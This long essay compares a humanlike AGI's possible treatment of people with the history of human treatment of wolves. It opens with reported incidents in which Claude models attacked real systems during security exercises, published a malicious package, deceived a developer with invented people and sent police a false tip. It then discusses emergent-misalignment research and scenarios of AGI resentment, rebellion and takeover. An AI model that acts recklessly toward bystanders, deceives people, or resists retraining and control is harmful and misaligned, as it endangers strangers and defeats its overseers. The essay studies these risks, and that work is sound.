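In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each happened during a security exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

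Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, to get its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but kept going in most of Anthropic's replays. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had accidentally made its task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model tried to quit eight times before it attacked a stranger's machine.

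Anthropic first described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It now judges that the models were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and has found that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

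Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. This is close to the best available test for carelessness, which is whether the prospect of harming bystanders changes what an AI does. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route.

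A perfectly indifferent AI would presumably have ignored that line too, unless it expected to get into trouble. Perhaps Mythos 5 gave some weight to strangers' interests or just cared about staying within its instructions. Either way, its own progress easily overrode this restraint. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when it had just been reminded which systems were part of the exercise, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

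"Reckless" describes how the models treated risk, but not what part the victims played in their plans. Opus 4.7 was trying to get the real company's data, so by the tests in the table it was using the company. Most of the fifteen systems that installed the package were of no use to Mythos 5, and any harm to them was a side effect. The system that leaked its credentials became useful to the model only after the leak.

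### The developer who said no

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published analyses of the clearest case of a model treating a real person as an obstacle. AISI had run a similar exercise with Mythos 5 in July, this time deliberately leaving internet access on. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to add malicious code to a stranger's software project. When the project's lead developer refused, it invented other people to assure him that the code was safe. He refused again, and the run ended when the model ran out of time.

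Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports AISI's finding that the model often acknowledged that it would cause harm and carried on. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who did that would be acting knowingly, or at least recklessly. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An explicit warning in its notes that real people could be hurt reduced its rate to 13%. But once it had begun, it stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers showed it that the developers were real.

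Infobae adds that Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing its own goals. The model deceived the developer to finish the task AISI had given it. A hunter paid by the pelt might similarly have killed a wolf without caring whether it had ever attacked a calf.

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder. In most of them, a model that could not finish a task as instructed worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls "persistence". In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the model submitted a message through a police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits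 During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's view that the model seemed to be making up sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

If so, the police were in much the same position as the locust, because the model gained nothing from them and seems not to have considered them. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic considered the cases in this report far less severe than the earlier break-ins, but the police called the two-month delay in telling them unacceptable, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

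In a simulated copy of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would have treated real bystanders. All the break-ins happened while models had been told to attack something and were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

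### Personas and motives

A *persona* is a character that a model portrays, a fairly consistent way of talking and acting that its training and the conversation bring out. A *motive* is something that an agent keeps pursuing as its circumstances change. The motive of the Ohio farmer who hamstrung his wolves was revenge. An actor could play him convincingly without wishing to harm any wolf. Most tests of emergent misalignment consist of single questions, so they show that a model can portray a hostile persona but not whether it has a hostile motive.

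Some evidence suggests that the hostility is shallow. Wang and colleagues completely reversed the effect of the insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Montana's stockmen, by contrast, stayed angry with wolves for decades, even as the wolves disappeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the misalignment depended heavily on minor features of the training data. Its models seemed to recover almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When researchers matched the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

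This does not prove that the models had no motive while they were misaligned. Fine-tuning changes a model directly, and a surgeon who could change a rancher's brain as easily might quickly remove even a real hatred of wolves.

Asking the models does not settle the question either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) made six versions of one model by fine-tuning each on a different kind of bad example. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. They also asked each version 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

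| Bad examples used in training | Chose the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial, medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% of runs | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models in the last three rows behaved badly but described themselves as good, so an investigator who relied on self-descriptions would have cleared half of the models in the table. A model that calls itself malicious may likewise be playing a character, and its description may not reflect what causes its behavior.

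Even a lasting hostility in a language model would be weak evidence about a humanlike AGI. Language models have no built-in social drives like those in Byrnes's model. They can learn from novels and court reports that a man may want revenge on whoever robbed his brother, and write about it convincingly, but as far as anyone knows nothing in them makes the robber's pain rewarding. A humanlike AGI might be more hostile than these models, because it could feel the desire for revenge that they only describe, or less hostile, because sympathy might restrain it. The recklessness of current models is somewhat better evidence, since developers will presumably reward any AGI for finishing its tasks, whatever other drives it has.

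However, it may not matter to the victim whether a model has a motive or is only playing a role. The Next Web makes this point about the blackmail, which harms the person just as much if the AI was playing an evil AI. MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer was public, whatever the reason for it. Levin, too, bases part of his forecast on models that act out malicious characters.

A persona might also last long enough to do serious damage. The four break-ins that Anthropic assessed took between 10 and 34 hours per run. Infobae reports that in the attack on the software project, Mythos 5's own progress notes helped convince it that its plan was sound. A model that had begun to act like a villain could stay in character in the same way, by reading what it had already done. Its developers might be able to correct it with 200 harmless examples, but only if they noticed in time and still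 controlled the model.

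## Which pattern a humanlike AGI would be more likely to follow

The ranchers who poisoned wolves, the settlers who ploughed up the locust's eggs and the biologists who returned wolves to Yellowstone in 1995 had much the same social instincts. An AGI with those instincts might therefore come to hate people, overlook them or look after them, and there is a reasonable argument for each outcome.

The pattern would depend partly on which human instincts the builders copied. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, imagines that a research group has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and built a powerful AGI on the same principles. So far the AGI is ruthless, lying and cheating whenever this earns it more reward. The programmers ask Byrnes what to put in its reward function, the code that plays the role of innate human drives. He would start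 from human social instincts but leave some out, since he doubts anyone wants an AGI with bloodlust or teenage angst.

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* says that if the programmers got the reward function wrong, the AGI would be callously indifferent to human welfare. Social instincts might prevent that, but they could also introduce hatred.

### Why it might come to hate people

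The argument for hostility has four steps:

1. People will restrain the AGI, retrain it and compete with it.
2. An AGI with instincts like ours will come to see those people as enemies.
3. It will extend its hostility to people in general.
4. It will then try to kill them.

People will almost certainly do what the first step describes. Developers already retrain models that misbehave, and the owners of an AGI will want to be able to switch it off. But only a few people would do these things, while many others would work with the AGI every day and some would thank it.

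People do not always turn against those who restrain them. Most children love their parents, for example, despite years of restraint. In Byrnes's model, good experiences with someone push the friend-or-enemy setting towards "friend", so an AGI that got most of its rewards from working with people might forgive them for a lot. It might not mind retraining, or it might dread it as a father would dread an operation that would make him stop loving his children.

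Yudkowsky has argued that evolution built resentment of ill-treatment into humans, and that an AI would not have it unless programmers wrote it in. That is a good reason not to expect resentment from most AIs, but it is much less reassuring about a humanlike AGI, because its builders would be copying the circuits that produce resentment in people.

Humans easily extend their hostility from individuals to groups. Ranchers who lost a calf to a wolf hunted wolves in general, not just the one that ate it. An AGI in a dispute over who controlled it might likewise come to see humans in general as its opponents. However, ranchers knew wolves mainly from the carcasses they left, while an AGI that talked to millions of people would know many of them well, including some who took its side.

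Even an AGI that hated everyone might not want them all dead, because it might want them to suffer, and dead people can't. Hatred would probably do the most harm by removing the sympathy that might stop the AGI from killing people for practical reasons. It could also lead the AGI to keep killing after those reasons no longer applied, much as people in Montana were still angry at wolves after most of the wolves there were gone.

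### Leaving out spite

Byrnes would give an AGI the two social rewards in his model that apply to friends and leave out the two that apply to enemies. The simplest way would be to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at positive.

The rough formula behind the earlier table of onlookers can illustrate what this would change. Suppose an engineer has retrained the AGI against its will and is now in distress, which counts as −8. The AGI fully recognises him as a person, considers him very important and has a setting of −0.8 towards him, so his distress gives it a reward of +6.4. If the programmers have fixed the setting at a minimum of +0.1, the same distress gives it a reward of −0.8, so it would slightly prefer him not to suffer. This rules out this kind of hatred, but the AGI might still kill him to remove an obstacle if it expected to lose more than 0.8 by letting him switch it off.

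Being unable to have enemies would also make it safer for an AGI to pay more attention to people. A person who pays more attention to an enemy may become crueller to him, but this AGI would only become more sympathetic as people came to seem more important to it.

Byrnes answers "Maybe!" when asked whether this is a good idea. He is not worried that an AGI without spite would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could do so out of sympathy for their victims. He is probably right, but sympathy for victims can also lead to killing, as it might with the screwworm.

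His more serious doubt is whether sympathy would still work without spite. In his model, people read another person's feelings by briefly simulating them, and an AGI without a major human emotion might have trouble doing so. He therefore thinks it might need a very low level of spite after all, or need it only temporarily during training.

A workaround would be to let the AGI watch many videos of people, then find the concepts it had formed for their emotions and label them, but the labels would be hard to maintain. If the programmers kept updating the AGI's reactions using a fixed system for telling good from bad, new technologies would eventually create situations that the system misclassified. If they stopped updating, the AGI's understanding would change until its old reactions no longer meant the same thing. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, though he notes that human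 societies face the same problem and mostly live with the first.

Editing instincts could have other side effects. Byrnes has wondered whether a sense of fairness develops from the same reactions as jealousy, in which case an AGI built without jealousy might not care about injustice.

Developers would also have to want to make the edit. Byrnes expects the people who build brain-like AGI not to take the risk of extinction seriously. Competing companies or armies might even prefer an AGI that enjoyed fighting. Hostility is therefore a real possibility if someone copies human instincts unedited, but much less likely if Byrnes's edit works and everyone adopts it.

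### Why its sympathy might not include people

An AGI could feel plenty of sympathy but none for humans. Byrnes compares this with most people's indifference to the welfare of bacteria. The human person detector reliably responds to family members and not to bacteria, but people differ on many cases in between, such as flies. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or because his friends do, and someone else may stop caring. These changes depend partly on which attitude feels better.

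Engineers could give an AGI a more dependable detector, since software can already recognise faces and speech. Byrnes would tune it to people and not animals, reasoning that people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. He would probably also reward the AGI for paying attention to people.

That last measure matters because a good detector doesn't help someone the AGI never thinks about. An AGI choosing a site for a power station might know the local population only as a number in a table, with no face or voice to trigger the detector. If it wanted the site badly, it would also have a motive not to look closer, just as people sometimes avoid thinking about the animals they eat.

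An AGI that extends its sympathy too widely could also be dangerous. Byrnes worries about one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears, but an AGI might also sympathize with other AIs. If they seemed to be suffering under human control, it might side with them against humans.

### Whether kindness would survive great power

An AGI that cares what people think of it might still stop behaving well once it no longer needed their approval. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time, and he presents it as a conversation between an optimist and a pessimist.

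The pessimist thinks Approval Reward makes people cooperate only because they have similar amounts of power and can catch and shame one another. Byrnes considers himself unusually honest, but when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could detect, so it would have no reason to imagine being found out. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

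The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which does not need an audience. People may try to act as Jesus or a cartoon character would admire, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them. The pessimist suspects that pride fades without some real approval and chance of exposure, since people start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But his power was not absolute, and one leader is very little evidence.

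The optimist then looks more closely at why Byrnes is honest. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would not much mind it, but he is hardly bothered by annoying people with his public opinions if he is confident he is right. This suggests that he is protecting his picture of himself as an honest person more than his reputation. An AGI that only feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

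Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the builders set them up correctly. In his example, a man might become proud of his knowledge of wine because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine so much that he comes to admire experts himself. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI, because one that learned from other people's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would make it dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, hoping that it would become proud of finding and sharing the truth.

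This plan might produce an honest AGI without producing a merciful one. An AGI could be proud of never lying and tell people truthfully that it was about to kill them. Byrnes suggests that compassion can develop in a similar way. Everyone learns that it is good to have compassionate people around, and many then become proud of being compassionate themselves. But an AGI that never needed anyone's compassion would have less opportunity to learn this.

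### Why stronger sympathy might not help

The builders could try to prevent indifference by making the AGI's sympathy very strong. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would produce roughly a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less suffering. A superintelligence with no other social drive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. It would care how people felt and would not hate them, but it would value their survival only as a source of pleasure.

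In humans, Approval Reward normally prevents this. In a second conversation, the pessimist fears that sympathy would eventually prevail. An AGI that followed society's norms might gradually shift those norms towards hedonium, perhaps without intending to. The optimist answers that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could notice the drift and disapprove.

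The optimist adds that unlimited sympathy would overwhelm every other motive and the faintest sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between ought to do good without dominating. Byrnes accepts this as a reason to think the problem is solvable, but admits that nobody knows the right strength. The argument doesn't quite prove that a safe strength exists. Sympathy strong enough to stop the AGI from killing people who threatened it might also be strong enough to make it override what they wanted, in which case no strength would be safe.

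### The argument from material need

The history of wolves also has a more hopeful reading. People exterminated wolves mainly to protect livestock. As fewer people farmed for a living, wolves became a problem for fewer people, and many began to like them and want them back. An AGI would not need livestock. If it were also powerful enough to have nothing to fear from people, even modest sympathy might be enough for it to spare them.

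Wolves have returned. Biologists released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone in 1995 and 1996, and their descendants spread across the region. Italy had only about 100 wolves left in the 1970s. *Physiological Responses and Safety Evaluation of Combined Fremont™ Snare and Medetomidine–Ketamine–Acepromazine Immobilization*, a study of how to capture and sedate Italian wolves, attributes their recovery to legal protection and to many people abandoning mountain farms after the Second World War. It puts Europe's wolf population at 21,500 or more by 2022, about 58% more than a decade earlier.

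Americans' opinions of animals have also changed. In 2014, 1,287 people rated how much they liked various animals, from 1 ("strongly like") to 7 ("strongly dislike"). *Changes in attitudes toward animals in the United States* (George, Slagle and colleagues, 2016) compared their answers with those of a 1978 survey.

| Animal | Average score in 1978 | Average score in 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1.70 | 1.78 |
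| Wolf | 3.98 | 3.10 |
| Coyote | 4.02 | 3.34 |
| Bat | 5.35 | 3.95 |
| Rat | 6.26 | 5.55 |
| Mosquito | 6.27 | 6.12 |
| Raccoon | 2.80 | 3.47 |

Between 1978 and 2014, the share of people with a positive view of wolves rose by 42%, to a majority. Attitudes toward mosquitoes, which still bite people, improved very little. But attitudes toward rats improved about as much as attitudes toward coyotes, although rats are still pests, so a decline in conflict cannot be the whole explanation. The wolf also rose only one place in the ranking of 26 animals, from fourteenth to thirteenth. George and colleagues caution that interviewers asked the questions in person in 1978, while people answered online in 2014, which could account for some of the change.

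Surveys in 19 American states support the same conclusion. Manfredo, Teel and colleagues (2020) questioned 12,673 people in 2004 and 20,674 in 2017 and 2018. They found that *mutualism*, the view that wild animals are part of one's social community and deserve care, had become more common. They distinguished it from *domination*, the view that wildlife is there for people to use.

*Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path* suggests that this happened in two stages. First, people became richer, better educated and more urban, so wild animals no longer endangered or fed them. Then, with little direct experience of wildlife, people increasingly thought of animals as having human traits. Films and other media encouraged this by showing animals that way, though nobody had set out to persuade people. If this is right, safety from wolves allowed people to see them as something like people,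 but was not enough by itself to make people care about them.

A humanlike AGI would be safe from people once it was powerful enough, but it might not go on to think of them as being like itself. It would probably know them too well to sentimentalise them the way people sentimentalise wolves they have never met.

### Where the argument is weaker

*Enduring cultural legacies affect Euro-American wildlife values* (Manfredo, Teel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18,477 people in 33 countries. Mutualism, which involves caring about wildlife, prevailed in Latin America, while domination was more common in the United States and Canada, the wealthier countries of British origin. Wealth and safety therefore don't seem to be enough to make people care more about wildlife. The paper links the difference to colonial history, religion and Indigenous ancestry. How an AGI treats humans might likewise depend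 as much on its upbringing as on its needs.

People can come to like predators more and still want them killed. *Attitudes toward predator control in the United States* (Slagle, Bruskotter and colleagues, 2017) found that Americans in 2014 still generally supported controlling predators to prevent losses of farm animals and other private property. However, they had become less comfortable with the methods, and rated many of them as less humane than people had in 1995.

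People are also more generous in surveys than when they have to decide. *Public perspectives and media reporting of wolf reintroduction in Colorado* reports that about 84% of Coloradans said they would vote to bring wolves back, but the measure passed by less than two percentage points in November 2020. Montana ranchers still lose calves to wolves, and in 2021 the state's legislature allowed private groups to reimburse wolf hunters for their expenses, which opponents called a new bounty.

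Most of Montana's cattle ranchers were running businesses that wolves made less profitable. They were not trying to avoid starvation, so it is also misleading to say that people once killed wolves out of need. An AGI with large ambitions could likewise see people as a drain on its resources, however rich it was. A new AGI might also have real needs, such as electricity and chips that people controlled.

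The people who welcomed wolves back were mostly the grandchildren of those who had killed them. They could restore wolves only because some had survived in Canada and elsewhere. An AGI that exterminated people and later regretted it would have no surviving humans from which to restore the population.

### Europe's wolves since 2025

The recovery of wolves in Europe is a test of what people do when an animal they have spared becomes a nuisance again. According to EcoWatch, Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, estimated that wolves kill 56,000 of the European Union's 279 million farm animals each year. That is about one in 5,000, though a few farmers bear most of the loss.

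In 2025, the EU weakened its protection of wolves. The European Parliament voted 371 to 162 in favour, according to its *Habitats Directive*. *Directive (EU) 2025/1237* (2025) moved wolves from the list of strictly protected animals to a list of animals that governments may allow people to hunt within limits. Member states have until 15 January 2027 to comply, but they may keep strict protection. By July 2025, Portugal, Belgium, Poland and the Czech Republic had said they would do so, according to Observador's *ONG pedem à UE que mantenha proteção estrita de lobos* (2025).

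Hunting rules have remained in dispute since then:

- In June 2026, Estonia's Supreme Court ruled that a 2020 order allowing hunters to kill 140 wolves had been unlawful, because officials had ignored the stricter treaty then in force (ERR News' *Supreme Court finds Environmental Board's 2020 wolf hunting quota illegal*).
- In November 2026, the European Commission again criticised Sweden for setting too low a reference value for its wolf population. Johansson (2026), in *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik*, reports that the Commission also questioned the new figure of 220.
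- In the same month, a court in Schwerin, in northern Germany, stopped a statewide order to shoot wolves because the wrong authority had issued it. Less than two weeks later, the state's agriculture minister was arranging for the shooting to go ahead through the districts, according to Wolfsschutz Deutschland's *Von wegen Klageerfolg* (2026), a post by a group that campaigns against it.

None of this amounts to a return to extermination. The EU still requires its members to keep wolf populations healthy, and wolves in Poland recovered strongly even though they were already on the less protected list. But Chapron, Epstein and colleagues (2025) warn in *Europeans support large carnivore recovery* that the EU has done little to enforce this requirement, and that Finland has treated the weaker listing as permission to exterminate its wolves.

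Their own survey of 10,807 people in 23 countries, conducted between 2022 and 2023, suggests that most Europeans do not want that. In every country, more people supported the return of wolves, bears and lynx than opposed it, and urban and rural respondents usually differed little. But in every country except Spain and Portugal, the most common view was that wolf numbers should stay about the same. Respondents also tended to oppose hunting, although it may be the only way to keep the numbers steady.

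An AGI that felt about people as Europeans feel about wolves might want people to survive, but not want more of them, and might do little to ensure their survival. In every country Chapron and colleagues surveyed, most people said they would not contact a politician to oppose the animals' recovery, and in every country except Portugal, most said they would not do so to support it. The researchers fear that this leaves decisions to hunters, farmers and other organised groups. Courts and the European Commission can restrain governments that go too far, but they could not restrain an AGI that had taken over.

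### Whether people spare only what costs them nothing

In a 2025 online forum exchange, one participant argued that humans had never willingly spared other species. People had exterminated or enslaved animals as far as they could, and had left alone only those that did not compete with them or that they could not wipe out. They had only recently begun to value conservation for its own sake, and were still bad at it. The participant added that farm animals, which make up most of the world's mammals and birds by weight, were living more miserably than ever.

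Another participant also reasoned about resources but was more hopeful. Most species now dying out are inconveniently expensive to save, and people make farm animals suffer because they get something valuable from them. An AI would have no such use for people and could leave them alive using very few resources. This participant therefore thought humanity had a moderate chance of surviving, especially if AIs kept some human sensibilities from their training. But people would get only a trivial share of the reachable universe, because giving them more would take a lot of resources.

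Wolves are a counterexample to the claim that people spare only animals that do not compete with them. In France alone, wolves eat more than 10,000 sheep a year, yet the French have not exterminated them again. Nepal has protected tigers that kill people. In both cases, people have chosen to accept harm they could avoid.

The losses from protecting wolves are small, though, and they usually fall on people other than those who support it. A Parisian who supports wolves does not lose any sheep. An AGI that spared people would give up its own resources, so its position would be closer to the shepherd's. But those resources might be a far smaller share of what a dominant AGI had than even one sheep is of a flock. The wolf's recovery is more relevant to how an AGI would treat people if that share is small.

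The hopeful participant was probably too quick to assume that an AGI would have no use for people. An AGI that wanted admiration might find people very useful, as the pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue feared. A humanlike AGI might therefore keep people alive more readily than an alien one would, but also treat them worse.

### How an AGI differs from a rancher

An AGI running on machines would lack some human motives for deliberate extermination, but it could more easily destroy people through carelessness. It would not compete with them for food, and it would have less reason to keep the air breathable. A rancher needs food, water and a mild climate, so however little he cared about wolves, he could not make Montana uninhabitable for them without ruining it for himself and his cattle.

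A humanlike AGI would also have had a different childhood from ours. People have sometimes raised wolves and chimpanzees in their families, and some of those animals later mauled people, because a loving home did not give them human instincts. A humanlike AGI would have the opposite problem, with instincts like ours but no human childhood to develop them in. Byrnes suggests letting it watch videos and talk with live people, and choosing which people it admires, which parents cannot do with teenagers. The builders could choose badly, or they could choose only themselves and end up with an AGI that sought their approval and cared little about anyone else.

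Human attitudes to wolves took generations to change. Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues (2017), in *Why social values cannot be changed for the sake of conservation*, argue that deliberate attempts to shift a society's values are unlikely to work, and that abrupt shifts follow large changes in people's circumstances. Programmers could edit an AGI's drives directly, at least while they controlled it. But it might think a hundred times as fast as a person, fitting a week's brooding into less than two hours, and turn against them before they noticed anything wrong. If it then took power, its circumstances would change more abruptly than any human society's ever have.

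A humanlike AGI would also differ from a rancher in its power. Montana's stockmen had to persuade a legislature that included mine owners who did not want to pay for dead wolves. Ranchers also had their own opinions of wolves, and some herders left them alone. Copies of one AGI might all have the same friend-or-enemy setting towards people. If that setting was friendly, there might be no copy that would organise a bounty on people, but if it was hostile, people might have no refuge like the one wolves had in Canada.

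The AGI would have the most reason to see people as enemies while they could still switch it off. Once nobody could threaten it, what happened to them would depend more on whether it still noticed them and cared about them.

Finally, people can bargain, whereas a wolf could not offer to leave the calves alone in return for its life. People could promise an AGI electricity, legal rights or a share of what it helped to produce. They could also promise not to build a rival, though they would struggle to prove they had kept that promise.

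In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader proposed making AIs so averse to risk that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. The reader cited an example in which this cut the payment needed for an AI's cooperation from 2% of the universe to $1.99. Byrnes replied with a case in which people need the AI's honest advice to stop another company's AI from killing everyone, including the AI they are paying. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving the AI everything it wants, and the AI is destroyed if it fails. If the AI gives honest advice instead, it gets $500 and survives, but only if people believe the advice and act on it. If the chance of that is 50% or less, honest advice is no safer than rebellion and pays far less, so even a very cautious AI would do better to rebel. The AI could also take the $500 for advice that only sounded good, but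 it would then be destroyed along with everyone else.

Humans would have the most to offer an AGI, and could do it the most harm, while it still relied on their power stations and chip factories. An AGI that disliked humans might refuse a deal that would benefit it, as people sometimes do with their enemies. One that felt some sympathy for humans would have a reason to keep its side of a deal after it no longer needed their help.
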